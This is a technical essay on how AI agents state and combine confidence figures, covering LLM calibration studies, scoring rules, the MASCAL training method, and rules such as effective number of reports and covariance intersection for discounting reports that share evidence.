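Confidence figures can be good in two ways. They are well calibrated if, for example, claims given 0.70 turn out true about 70% of the time. They rank claims well if true claims tend to get higher figures than false ones. The usual measure of ranking, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher figure than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A model can rank claims well even if its figures are all far too high.

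Developers publish little about either. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also argue that most benchmarks reward overconfidence by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (November 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra how likely it was to settle each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its average estimate was 0.617, but it settled only nine, a rate of 0.103. The selection of problems probably widened the gap, because the model had picked conjectures it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and selecting this way tends to favor problems it overrates. It was better at ranking the conjectures by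 how likely it was to settle them, with an AUROC of 0.714, though nine successes are not many to judge by.

Models are usually overconfident on more ordinary work too, but by very different amounts:

- On multiple-choice questions with images, all eight models tested by Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, were overconfident. The gap between average confidence and accuracy was about 10 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated, and reached 60 points for the worst.
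- When judging whether text contained made-up statements, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were overconfident by 16 and 18 points, according to *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026).
- Halfway through long tasks, the agents in *Last Step Matters* (2026) gave themselves a 77% chance of success on average, and 31% of the attempts succeeded.
- In *AgentTime* (2026), Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their own programming work by about 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on some runs that really scored below 50, while Opus 5 usually *underrated* itself, typically by more than 10 points.

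Confidence figures can also fail to rank claims correctly. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to whether the model was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. So D can't assume that a claim with a higher figure is more likely to be true, or correct every figure by some standard amount.

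### Keeping score

The simplest way to make the figure worth sending is to check it against outcomes. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), averaged over many claims. Lower scores are better, and honest reporting gives the lowest expected score. If A believes a claim is 70% likely, it expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 0.70 and about 0.27 for exaggerating to 0.95. This influences A only if somebody trains or selects agents by their scores.

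ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored 15 models this way in July on 200 four-choice questions. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that.

D can also use a track record to correct a badly calibrated figure. In Khaitan and colleagues' experiment, the model gave eight conjectures a probability between 0.80 and 0.89, and settled three of them. D should read "0.85" from this model, on this kind of problem, as roughly 0.38. D can also treat the figure as evidence with a likelihood ratio. The model gave a figure in that range to three of the nine conjectures it settled (33%) and to five of the 78 it didn't (6.4%), so the ratio is about 5. Eight cases are too few to rely on, but the method works for any agent with a longer record.

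Checking only low-confidence claims would miss the confident mistakes. Choi and colleagues group an agent's answers into bands by stated confidence and have people check a random sample from each band. This gives a sound estimate of overall accuracy even if the confidence figures are poor, because they are used only to group the answers. In simulations with GPT-5.5, 200 checks gave a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points when bigger bands got more checks, and 4.6 points when every band got the same number. Replacing the human checkers with an AI judge rarely reduced the number of human checks needed, because people still have to measure the judge's error rates. Even under favourable assumptions, it did so in only 6 of 56 pairings of models on text questions, and in none on questions with images.

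D can keep the record itself, but may see only a few of A's claims. A third party could collect results from many receivers, provided they all trust it. Either is better than relying on A's own account of its record. The record should be separate for each model version and each kind of claim. Someone who had learned to take 20 points off Opus 4.8's ratings of its own programming would have made Opus 5's worse. (*AgentTime* questioned the two models in slightly different ways, which may explain part of the change.)

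### Training agents to state a probability and use it

MASCAL, a training method from October, tries to improve the figure at its source. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, have each agent finish its task, then write a short analysis of what could be wrong with its answer. The agent doesn't write a number. Software reads the model's internal scores for two special markers, "high" (H) and "low" (L), and converts them into a probability:

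c = 1 / (1 + e^(L − H))

Training rewards the agent for correct answers and, separately, for an analysis that leads to a good Brier score. A third signal adjusts the probability directly towards the outcome. Fan and colleagues then freeze the sending agent and train the receiver on its real reports, including the mistakes. They hide the sender's figure and measure which parts of the receiver's output become more or less likely. They give those parts more weight, so the receiver learns most from the decisions where it used the figure.

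All the agents started as Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, including results for a comparison system that was trained on the same tasks but sent no confidence figure. For the last two columns, Fan and colleagues took the finished MASCAL system and either hid the sender's figure or replaced it with a random one.

| Task | No confidence figure | MASCAL | Figure hidden | Figure random |
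|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent continues another's web research | 47.5 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 49.3 |
| One agent combines two research reports | 54.8 | 61.5 | 55.0 | 54.8 |
| One agent reviews another's logic answer | 73.9 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 73.9 |
| One agent reviews another's maths answer | 72.9 | 78.7 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

In the research tasks, most of the improvement disappeared when the figure was hidden. The receiver was using the figure, and it ran more searches when the sender's confidence was low. However, a system that has always had the figure might also do badly without it simply because it isn't used to that. In the review tasks, most of the improvement remained, so it must have come largely from the training and not from the message. A reviewer can see the whole solution and judge it directly, whereas a researcher who receives one finding has less to go on.

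The results also support Prakash's claim that a bad figure is worse than none, but only on one of four tasks. When Fan and colleagues left out the signal that adjusts the probability directly, accuracy on combining reports fell to 51.8%, below the 54.8% of the system with no figure. On the other three tasks, this poorly calibrated version still did better than the system with no figure.

The results depended heavily on how the probability was read. When agents wrote their confidence as text, accuracy on the first research task was only 50.0%, and the sender's figures on logic questions ranked answers no better than chance. This limits who can use MASCAL, because many commercial models don't expose their internal scores. Fan and colleagues also tested only agents built from the same model, on questions with clear right answers.

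### The case for sending no number

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that a stated confidence is just more generated text. On this view, a language model learns from training how people talk when they feel sure, but not how often those people are right. Lin and colleagues' experiments give this some support. On tasks of up to 50 steps, agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. And if A sends the article and the journal's record, D can work out a probability without A's opinion.

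I would not say that the objection settles the matter.

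## Combining reports that share evidence

Agent D needs a rule for combining confidence figures even when each one is well calibrated. Suppose two sources report that the factory has stopped, and each is right 70% of the time. If D starts from even odds, its confidence should be 0.70 if the second source copied the first, and about 0.845 if the two are independent. With the costs used earlier, D should change supplier only if its confidence is above 0.80, so it should stay in the first case and switch in the second.

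In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) proves that D can't tell from the messages alone which answer is right. The title refers to the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a network poses as many. An "epistemic Sybil" is a report that looks like further support but adds no information to the reports D already has. Even an honest summary of an earlier report is an epistemic Sybil.

### Why the messages can't settle it

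1. If the second report is a copy, the chance that both say "stopped" is 0.70 when the factory has stopped and 0.30 when it is running. The odds are 7:3, a probability of 0.70.
2. If the reports are independent, those chances are 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 and 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. The odds are 49:9, a probability of about 0.845.
3. D receives the same two messages in both cases. A rule that uses only the messages and the 70% figure must therefore give the same answer in both.
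4. The two correct answers are 0.145 apart, so any single answer is wrong by at least 0.072 in one of the cases.

The best compromise is 0.772, which is correct in neither case. Picking an answer at random doesn't help, because the average error is still at least 0.072 in at least one of the two cases. With three agreeing reports, the correct answers are 0.70 and 0.93, and the unavoidable error rises to 0.11.

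D could fall back on a guess about how common copying is. If half of all second reports are copies, D should assign a probability of 0.753 when two reports agree. This is closer to 0.70 than to 0.845 because agreement is itself a sign of copying: copies always agree, while independent reports of this quality agree only 58% of the time. D can't do better on average without knowing the reports' ancestry, but it would still keep the old supplier in every case where the reports were independent and switching was right.

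Bara's companion result is that however many agents summarise, translate or criticise the journal's article, their reports together can't contain more information about the factory than the article did, because someone could write all of them from the article alone. Information theorists call this limit the data-processing inequality.

Language models complicate this slightly, because they also draw on their training. If a model learned in training that the factory closes every March for maintenance, it might add this to a paraphrase of the article, which would then contain evidence from a second source. Bara therefore treats a model's parameters as possible evidence in their own right. The agent should list such knowledge as a separate root in the message record.

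### What a second reading is worth

Reports with a common root can still provide more evidence than a single report. Agent B added nothing because it shortened A's note without opening the article. But another agent that opened the article itself might notice something A missed or correct something A misread.

Bara models this with numerical estimates. Suppose several agents read the same memo and estimate a company's revenue. Part of each agent's error comes from the memo, and is the same for all of them. The rest comes from the agent's own reading. Let σ² be the variance (the average squared error) due to the memo, and ν² the variance due to reading. If the reading errors are unrelated, averaging m estimates shrinks only the second part:

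variance of the average = σ² + ν²/m

A single estimate has variance v = σ² + ν². The memo's share of that, r = σ²/v, is also the correlation between the errors of any two estimates. Replacing σ² with rv and ν² with (1 − r)v gives

variance of the average = v × (1 + r(m − 1)) / m

Independent estimates of the same quality would need only m/(1 + r(m − 1)) reports to reach this variance, because the average of k independent reports has variance v/k. That is the effective number of reports:

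effective number = m / (1 + r(m − 1))

When r is 0, every report counts in full, and when r is 1, all of them together count as one. For values between 0 and 1, the effective number of reports rises with m but never exceeds 1/r, however many agents read the memo.

Agents that run on the same model may also misread the memo in the same way. If their reading errors have correlation γ, the correlation between reports becomes r = (σ² + γν²)/(σ² + ν²), and the formula for the effective number stays the same.

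Bara measured these quantities on memos about 100 fictional companies. The estimates were about 2,519 for σ², 5,108 for ν² and 0.719 for γ. This gives an r of 0.33 if one ignores the repeated mistakes and 0.81 if one includes them.

| Readings of one memo | Effective number, unrelated reading errors (r = 0.33) | Effective number, repeated errors included (r = 0.81) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
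| 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

So sixteen readings of one memo are worth about 1.2 independent reports. After the first reading, it is much better to have an agent read a second, independent memo once, which would bring the total to 2, than to have it reread the first memo fifteen times.

### Bara's experiments

Bara tested the model with more than 20,000 calls to one small language model. Each memo gave one division's revenue outright, a second's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth on the previous quarter, and the agent had to work out the total. The companies were fictional, so the language model could not know the answer from its training. When it had only a company's name, its error was about five times that of always guessing the average.

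Two rules then combined the estimates for 300 other companies. One treated every report as independent, and the other allowed for the shared memo. Each rule produced an interval meant to contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The independence rule's interval contained it 94.0% of the time with one report per company and 26.3% of the time with 32 reports from the same memo.

The interval had become much narrower, although the estimate had hardly improved. Going from one reading to 32 reduced the variance of the average by only 18%, from 9,177 to 7,510.

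The rule that allowed for the shared memo did far better, with 85.0% to 94.0% of its intervals containing the true revenue. It was still somewhat overconfident because it treated the reading errors as unrelated, so its calculated variance fell to 2,678. When Bara included the repeated mistakes, 94.0% to 95.3% of the intervals contained the true revenue at every number of reports. Bara decided to test this version after seeing the simpler one fail, so the result is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. But all the settings came from the separate set of 100 companies, so Bara did not tune them to the results.

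A second experiment kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. With one memo, the independence rule's intervals contained the true value 40.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the rule that allowed for sharing. With 16 separate memos, the figure was 92.7% for both rules. The number of reports does not harm the independence rule when each report has its own root.

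The values of r apply only to this model and this kind of memo. A better model would not necessarily have a lower r. If a model never misread anything, ν² would be 0 and r would be 1, because every reading would be identical. Repeated reading helps most when the reader's errors vary from one attempt to the next.

### Why similar wording is a poor guide

Software can look for copies by comparing the text of reports, which might help when provenance is missing. Bara tested one such program on another 200 fictional companies, with four reports on each, based either on one memo or on four independent ones. Independently of the number of memos, Bara replaced the written explanations in the reports with stock text, worded either alike or differently. The program grouped the reports by similarity, and the number of groups was meant to show the number of independent sources.

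Changing the wording changed the average number of groups by 1.425. Going from one memo to four changed it by 0.040, too little to distinguish from zero. Adjusting the program's similarity threshold didn't solve the problem. At every threshold, the program either merged at least 84.6% of the similarly worded pairs from different memos or separated at least 84.6% of the differently worded pairs from the same memo.

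This was a deliberately hard test, because the stock text had nothing to do with where the estimates came from. The result doesn't show how often the method fails in ordinary use, where similar wording often does come from copying. If a web page and the journal share whole paragraphs, D has good reason to investigate. But different wording is hardly any evidence that two reports are independent, because language models routinely reword things.

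### Discounting yes-or-no claims

The effective number of reports is exact for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors that are all equally correlated. The factory claim is either true or false, so the method must be adapted. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) groups sources by common origin and applies the same discount to the logarithms of their likelihood ratios. In terms of odds, this means raising the likelihood ratio to the power of the effective number of reports instead of the actual number.

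Suppose D has three reports with a likelihood ratio of 7/3 each, and r is 0.5. The effective number of reports is 3/(1 + 0.5 × 2) = 1.5. Starting from even odds, D gets odds of (7/3)^1.5, or about 3.56, which is a probability of 0.78. The probability would be 0.70 if the reports were copies and 0.93 if they were independent.

The discount is an approximation. If there is a 50% chance that all three reports are copies of one original and a 50% chance that they are independent, the correlation between any two is also 0.5, but the exact answer is 0.76. The discounted figure of 0.78 is still much closer to that than the 0.93 that comes from treating the reports as independent. Wu calls the discount a heuristic that is exact only when r is 0 or approaches 1, and has not yet tried it in the system the paper describes.

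The same paper raises a problem with rules that add up only the reports in favour of a claim. Suppose an agent reports a claim in 90% of the cases where it is true and 20% of the cases where it is false, and the starting probability is 0.20. If two out of three independent agents report the claim, its probability is 0.39. If two out of six do, it is about 0.001. A rule that counts only positive reports gives both cases the same result, so D also needs to hear from agents that looked and found nothing. These negative reports can also rely on the same source. If four agents searched the same news archive and it doesn't cover that region, their four failures to find a story should count as no more than one.

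D can't estimate r from how often agents agree, because they may all be right or all be making the same mistake. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, give the example of three AI reviewers that recommend 200 of 1,000 papers, of which human experts then accept 120. The recommendations alone would have been just as consistent with the experts accepting none of the 200 or all of them. Chang and Zhang prove that this holds for any number of reviewers if they all depend on a shared view of the papers.

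Estimating r therefore requires a set of claims already verified by other means, such as those about Bara's 100 companies. Operators can also check for problems afterwards. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends comparing a system's stated uncertainty with its actual errors, and treating a persistent mismatch as a sign of an overlooked correlation, timing error or fault in the noise model.

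### Leaving out what the receiver supplied

Engineers faced versions of this problem long before language models. The simplest case is an echo. Suppose A and B both start at even odds. A has read the journal's article, which has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, and B has separate evidence with a ratio of 2. A tells B its odds, and B correctly calculates combined odds of 7/3 × 2 = 14/3, or a probability of 0.82.

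B now sends its new odds back to A. If A multiplies them by its own, it gets odds of 98/9, or a probability of 0.92, which counts the article twice because it is in both figures. If they repeat the exchange, A has counted the article five times and B's evidence three times, and its probability is 0.998. Neither agent has gathered any new evidence since the first message. *State Estimation* (2026) illustrates what it calls circular reasoning with a similar pair of estimators that repeatedly send each other their latest estimates.

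Pearl's *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982) solved this for networks of linked variables. Each variable has its own processor, which exchanges messages with its neighbours. Before a processor uses a belief sent by its parent, it divides out its own last message to that parent. In the example, A would divide B's 14/3 by the 7/3 that A had supplied. That leaves 2, which is B's own evidence, so A also arrives at 14/3. The arithmetic is the same if B does the division before sending.

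Pearl illustrates the rule with tokens that move along the links of the network. When a processor absorbs a token, it sends new ones along every link except the one the token came from. The tokens eventually run out, so new evidence passes through the network once and stops.

This works because Pearl's networks are trees, with only one path between any two points. The factory network is not a tree, because the journal's article reaches D through both B and C. D sent nothing to either of them, so it has no message of its own to divide out.

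### Removing shared evidence when the paths are known

Sensor network engineers call this wider problem data incest. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (Hamdi and Krishnamurthy, 2013) illustrates it with restaurant reviews. A customer posts a poor rating, which influences a second customer to post another. The first customer sees the second rating, takes it as confirmation and posts a third. The site now has three poor ratings, all influenced by the first customer's original opinion.

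Hamdi and Krishnamurthy's solution relies on the site's administrator, who knows which ratings each customer could have seen. The administrator can use this to compute a combined belief that counts each customer's information once. This is possible only if the network of who saw what meets a certain condition, for which they give an exact test. They do not cover cases where the administrator doesn't know the network.

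The arithmetic for two reports with a known overlap is short. Suppose B has read the article and also has a customs record with a likelihood ratio of 2, so its odds are 14/3. C has read the same article and has talked to a haulage company, which gives a ratio of 3, so its odds are 7. The combined odds are

(B's odds × C's odds) / odds from the shared evidence = (14/3 × 7) / (7/3) = 14

This is a probability of 0.93. Without the division, the odds would be 98/3 and the probability 0.97. A rule of the same form removes shared starting odds from several agents' reports, with those odds taking the place of the common evidence.

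For this calculation, D needs to know which evidence B and C share and how much that evidence contributed. The lists of evidence roots identify the article as the overlap, and D can get the article's contribution from A's confidence entry if the entry includes A's starting and final probabilities. With only a list of roots and one final figure from each of B and C, D could detect the double counting but not calculate its size.

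It is easier to avoid the overlap in the first place. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends that machines exchange what is new in their measurements where possible, instead of their full updated estimates. Agent B would then send the customs record's ratio of 2 and a reference to the article, and D would multiply in each piece of evidence only once.

### When nobody knows what is shared

When D can't find out where a report came from, the standard method for combining numerical estimates is covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann proposed in 1997. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) gives an example with two estimates of the same quantity, each with a variance of 1. Their average has a variance of 0.5 if their errors are independent, but 1 if one estimate is a copy of the other. Covariance intersection gives 1, because that is the only one of the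 two figures that is safe in both cases.

In general, the method chooses a weight ω between 0 and 1 and calculates the combined variance P from the two reported variances:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

Treating the estimates as independent would mean adding 1/P₁ and 1/P₂ in full. The weights here add up to 1, so any information in both estimates counts only once. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) proves that the combined estimate never understates its error, whatever the correlation, as long as the two original estimates don't understate theirs.

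For a single number, this caution means that the method keeps the estimate with the smaller variance and ignores the other. With variances of 1 and 4, for example, P is smallest when ω is 1, which gives the first estimate all the weight. Combining helps when each estimate is more precise in a different respect. Suppose two robots are locating an object. The first robot's estimate has a variance of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, and the second's has the reverse. Equal weights give a variance of 1.6 in each direction, for a total of 3.2, compared with 5 for either robot alone. If the robots' errors were known to be independent, the variance would be 0.8 in each direction, half as much.

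Overconfidence can also make later estimates less accurate. In a simulation by Forsling and colleagues, a car and a truck track a van approaching a junction and repeatedly exchange their estimates. When the car treats the truck's estimates as independent, its own estimate of the van's position becomes so overconfident that it gives too little weight to new measurements, and its estimated track overshoots when the van turns.

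*Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* (Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues) proves that covariance intersection gives the tightest safe bound for two estimates when nothing is known about their correlation. For three or more estimates, a better bound may exist. From the message records, D will often know some of the overlap but not all of it. Methods for that situation are less settled, and *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) calls it an active area of research.

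A similar result holds for decisions about a yes-or-no claim. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) studies which strategy has the best guaranteed payoff when the decision-maker knows how good each source is but not how the sources are related. If there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, that strategy is to use the best single source and ignore the rest.

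Their example is a treatment for Covid that is worth 30 to a patient with Covid and −20 to one with flu, where the two diseases are equally common. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients, and a fever in 50% and 10%. Treating everyone with a cough yields an average of 8.5 per patient, and treating everyone with a fever yields 6.5. No rule that uses both symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5. If doctors assumed the symptoms were independent, they would treat patients with either one and expect 8.75, but with the least favourable correlation they would get only 7.5. Treating everyone with a cough therefore gives up 0.25 if the symptoms are independent, but avoids a possible loss of 1.

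A best-source rule can rely on different agents for different questions. When de Oliveira and colleagues add a second treatment, for flu, the best strategy is to decide on one treatment from the cough and the other from the fever. D could likewise rely on the journal for whether the factory has stopped and on a haulage company for whether deliveries are late.

This approach guards against the worst case even when that case is unlikely. If two reports share only a little evidence, ignoring one of them wastes most of its information. The guarantee also covers only a rule's average result over many uses, so the best source may still be wrong in a particular case.

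### Choosing a rule

Bara distinguishes between reports that are independent, reports whose dependence is known, and reports whose dependence is unknown. These three cases lead to the following rules for agent messages.

| What D knows | What D does | Two agreeing reports, each right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The reports are independent | Multiplies their likelihood ratios | 0.845 |
| The reports share a root, and D knows how they used it | Counts the root once, adds any separate evidence, and discounts repeated readings by the effective number | 0.70 for a copy; more for a second reading |
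| Nobody knows whether they share a root | Uses the best single report, or covariance intersection for numbers, until somebody finds out | 0.70 |

D should use the first rule only if it has some positive reason to believe the reports' errors are unrelated, such as knowing that they came from two correspondents who each visited the factory on the day in question. Different names in the lists of roots are not enough, because the journal and a local newspaper might both have relied on the same unnamed union official. Reports with no common source can also be wrong together. Forsling and colleagues point out that two trackers' errors become correlated when the thing they are tracking changes course unpredictably, even if the trackers never communicate. In the factory case, two independent reports from Monday would both be out of date if production restarted on Thursday.

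For the second rule, the steps in the message record matter as much as the roots. "B summarised A's note" describes a copy, which adds nothing, while "B read the article" describes a second reading, which adds a little even though it has the same root.

The third rule applies to the web page that agent C found, because the record lists the page's source as "unknown". D's confidence therefore stays at 0.70 after C's report. If C later discovers that the page copied the journal, D applies the second rule instead, and its confidence is still 0.70. If C discovers that the site sent its own reporter, and the site is as reliable as the journal, D can raise its confidence to 0.845.

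Most real collections of messages need more than one rule. D can sort the messages into groups by root, apply the second rule within each group, and multiply the results from groups it knows are independent.

The value of learning whether two reports share a root can be calculated, and it is sometimes small. Suppose again that half of all second reports are copies, so D assigns the claim a probability of 0.753 and stays with its supplier. Learning the reports' ancestry would change that decision only if they turned out to be independent. With the $80,000 and $100,000 costs from the factory case, this information is worth about $1,600 on average, while a call that settled whether the factory was running would be worth about $15,000. When D can check the claim directly, it should usually do so before investigating the sources.

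### Testing with an inserted copy

Bara's definition of a sound combining rule suggests a simple test for any receiving agent. The agent's answer should not change when a new report adds no information to the ones it already has. A tester can give D a set of messages, record its answer, then add a copy of one message and ask again.

The copy should resemble the copies D will receive in practice. The tester can reword it, send it under another agent's name, or pass it through two relays, as long as its record correctly traces it to the same root. In the factory case, D's confidence should be 0.70 with or without the copy. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the tester needs to run both versions many times and compare the averages.

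An agent could pass this test by ignoring every message after the first, so the tester must also add an independent report and check that D moves from 0.70 to about 0.845. Bara's impossibility result means that an agent must use the provenance to pass both checks, because the copy and the independent report can have identical text.

Variations of this test catch other faults. If the tester adds a copy with its source marked "unknown", D should stay at 0.70 and, ideally, ask where the report came from. To test for the echo that Pearl's rule prevents, the tester can send D's own earlier conclusion back to it through another agent, which should not make D more confident. Copies of a report against the claim should not change D's confidence either.

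Ordinary software that follows the rules in the table can pass these tests exactly. A language model instructed to count each source once is less certain to pass. The tests assume that the records are truthful, so they offer no protection against an agent that gives a copy a forged root.

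## Getting the receiving model to use provenance

Agent D could receive a record showing that all three reports come from one journal article, describe this correctly when asked, and still put the probability of a stoppage at 0.93. Language models often identify a fact about a source but don't use it in their decisions.

### Recognising a cue without acting on it

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) reports October tests of 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In one test, two sources make conflicting statements. One source was right in seven of its last eight reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers ask the model in one session which source has the better record, and in another which statement it believes. They then swap the two track records, leave everything else unchanged and ask again.

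The swap effect is the resulting change, in percentage points, in how often the model chooses a given statement. It is 100 if the model always switches sides and 0 if its choices stay the same. Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for these choices, but 100 is the sensible result if both statements start out equally likely. A source that is right half the time on a two-way question gives no information, while the better source's report has a likelihood ratio of 7.

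The independence effect is how much the model's choices change when reports come from separate original records instead of sharing one. Its ideal value depends on the other evidence. The table shows results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

| Model | Identified the better source | Swap effect (points) | Independence effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
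| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models could nearly always identify the better source, but Qwen3.8-27B never changed its choice on that basis. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.4 are almost opposites, so an operator who replaced one with the other would get a receiver that responds to quite different fields of the message record.

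GPT-6 Sol's 0.7 understates its sensitivity to shared roots. The scenarios behind that figure also varied the sources' histories, which moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94.3 points, so independence could have moved them by 5.7 points at most. In another test, two speakers relayed two messages, and changing only whether the messages had one root or two moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points and GPT-5.4's by 75.0.

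The same tests measured the effect of repetition, which should have no effect. Repeating a report moved Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 17.3 points, and having a second speaker relay it added another 9.7. Together, these changes had as much effect as replacing the copy with a report from a separate root (27.0 points). GPT-5.4's choices moved by 2.7 points for repetition, another 1.3 for the second speaker, and 75.0 for the separate root, which is much closer to what D requires.

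This gap also appears outside provenance. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) asked models to judge a proposed answer and, in a separate trial, to solve the problem with that answer in view. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a wrong answer when judging it still adopted it when solving the problem in 93–100% of cases. Asking a model about its sources is therefore a poor test of whether it will use them properly.

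### One clinical trial, two publications

A clinical trial often leads to several papers, so a reader who counts papers will overestimate the number of trials. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make this mistake. In one case, the model first receives the main report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. It then receives either a later analysis of STRIVE or a report of ARISE, a separate trial of the same drug.

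When asked directly, GPT-5.5 identified ARISE as the independent trial in all 10 requests. But when separate requests asked it to weigh the evidence, it marked the later STRIVE paper as independent corroboration in all 5. It made the same mistake with an asthma drug and a class of kidney drugs. It was correct in all 45 requests that added either an exact repeat or nothing. The mistake occurred when two texts looked different but came from the same source, as a claim and its paraphrase do.

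Krishna and colleagues then gave the models trial identifiers and told them to combine the evidence by trial. In two further cases, GPT-5.5's error rate fell from 4 out of 5 to 0 out of 5, and the model still gave the independent trials credit every time. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, two small models, made the error in 5 out of 5 requests even with the instruction.

The test covers only a handful of medical topics. Repeating a request shows how consistent a model is on that topic, but not how common the error is across medicine. Only the label "independent corroboration" counts as an error, because a second paper on the same trial can legitimately add detail.

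### Three reprints of one story

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on claims about invented people, so the reports were the models' only evidence. The models had to call each claim true or false after seeing either one report or three identical copies from different outlets. Some prompts with three copies added a note that all of them reprinted one wire story, and others added a table that listed the same original source for each. The table below gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

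| Model | One report | Three copies | Copies and note | Copies and table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| phi4 (14 billion) | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, because nothing in the prompts distinguished the two. The test therefore measures how well models count, not whether they can detect lies. A model that counted correctly would have the same figure in all four columns.

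Three reprints of the same report raised phi4's acceptance of false claims from 21% to 90%. A note saying that the three reports were really one lowered it to 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The note had too large an effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model had accepted 64% of the claims when given one report, so the note should have returned its acceptance rate to about 64%. Instead, it accepted none of the claims, true or false.

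Part of this overreaction comes from forcing the model to choose between true and false. When Metales and colleagues also allowed "Unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that answer for 89% of the false claims with one report and for all of them with the note. A receiver that can answer "Unsure" will probably do less damage when it gives a provenance note too much weight.

Metales and colleagues also tried removing the copies before the model received them. A program grouped reports that appeared to copy one another and passed only the earliest report from each group to the model. They tested this on 15,084 real news articles into which they had inserted claims. phi4's acceptance of false claims fell from 0.57 to 0.09 when the copies were reprints. It fell from 0.67 to 0.14 when a language model had reworded the copies, and to 0.34 when that model had also invented details. Acceptance of true claims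 fell by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and by 10 points for Llama 3.2, because repetition had also been making Llama 3.2 more likely to accept true claims.

The result for reprints looks better than it should, because the researchers had found those reprints with the same detector. The results for reworded copies don't have this problem. A comparison of wording caught none of the 10,260 reworded copies, so the program also checked whether each report contained names, figures or quotations missing from the earlier one. That check was good at catching machine rewrites, but it caught only 17% of articles in which human journalists had worked from the same source.

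With message records, D's software can often read the grouping from the roots and steps instead of inferring it from the text. But it would still miss agent C's web page unless somebody had recorded that the page was a copy.

None of the four models is among today's leading systems, so the acceptance rates are a poor guide to how a current model would behave. Removing copies has one advantage with any model, because it doesn't rely on an instruction that the model might ignore or apply too strongly.

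### When counting once is the wrong rule

D. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested an obvious instruction, "Count each source once", in late October on artificial cases for which they could calculate the correct probability.

Their cases can be translated into the factory story. Suppose a local informant tells three correspondents whether the factory has stopped, and each correspondent files a report. A report can be wrong because the informant was wrong or because the correspondent garbled the message. Each report is right 65% of the time, but the mix of the two kinds of error varies. If all three reports say that the factory has stopped, the right conclusion depends on that mix:

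| Correlation between the reports' errors | Informant is right | Correspondent garbles the message | Number of independent reports that three agreeing ones are worth | Correct probability, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 20% | 1.702 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 69% | 10% | 1.274 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1 | 0.65 |

In the second row, the chance that all three reports are "stopped" is 0.387 if the factory has stopped and 0.135 if it is running, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.87. A single report has a ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, and 1.86 raised to the power of 1.702 is also about 2.87. Three agreeing reports therefore provide as much evidence as 1.702 independent ones.

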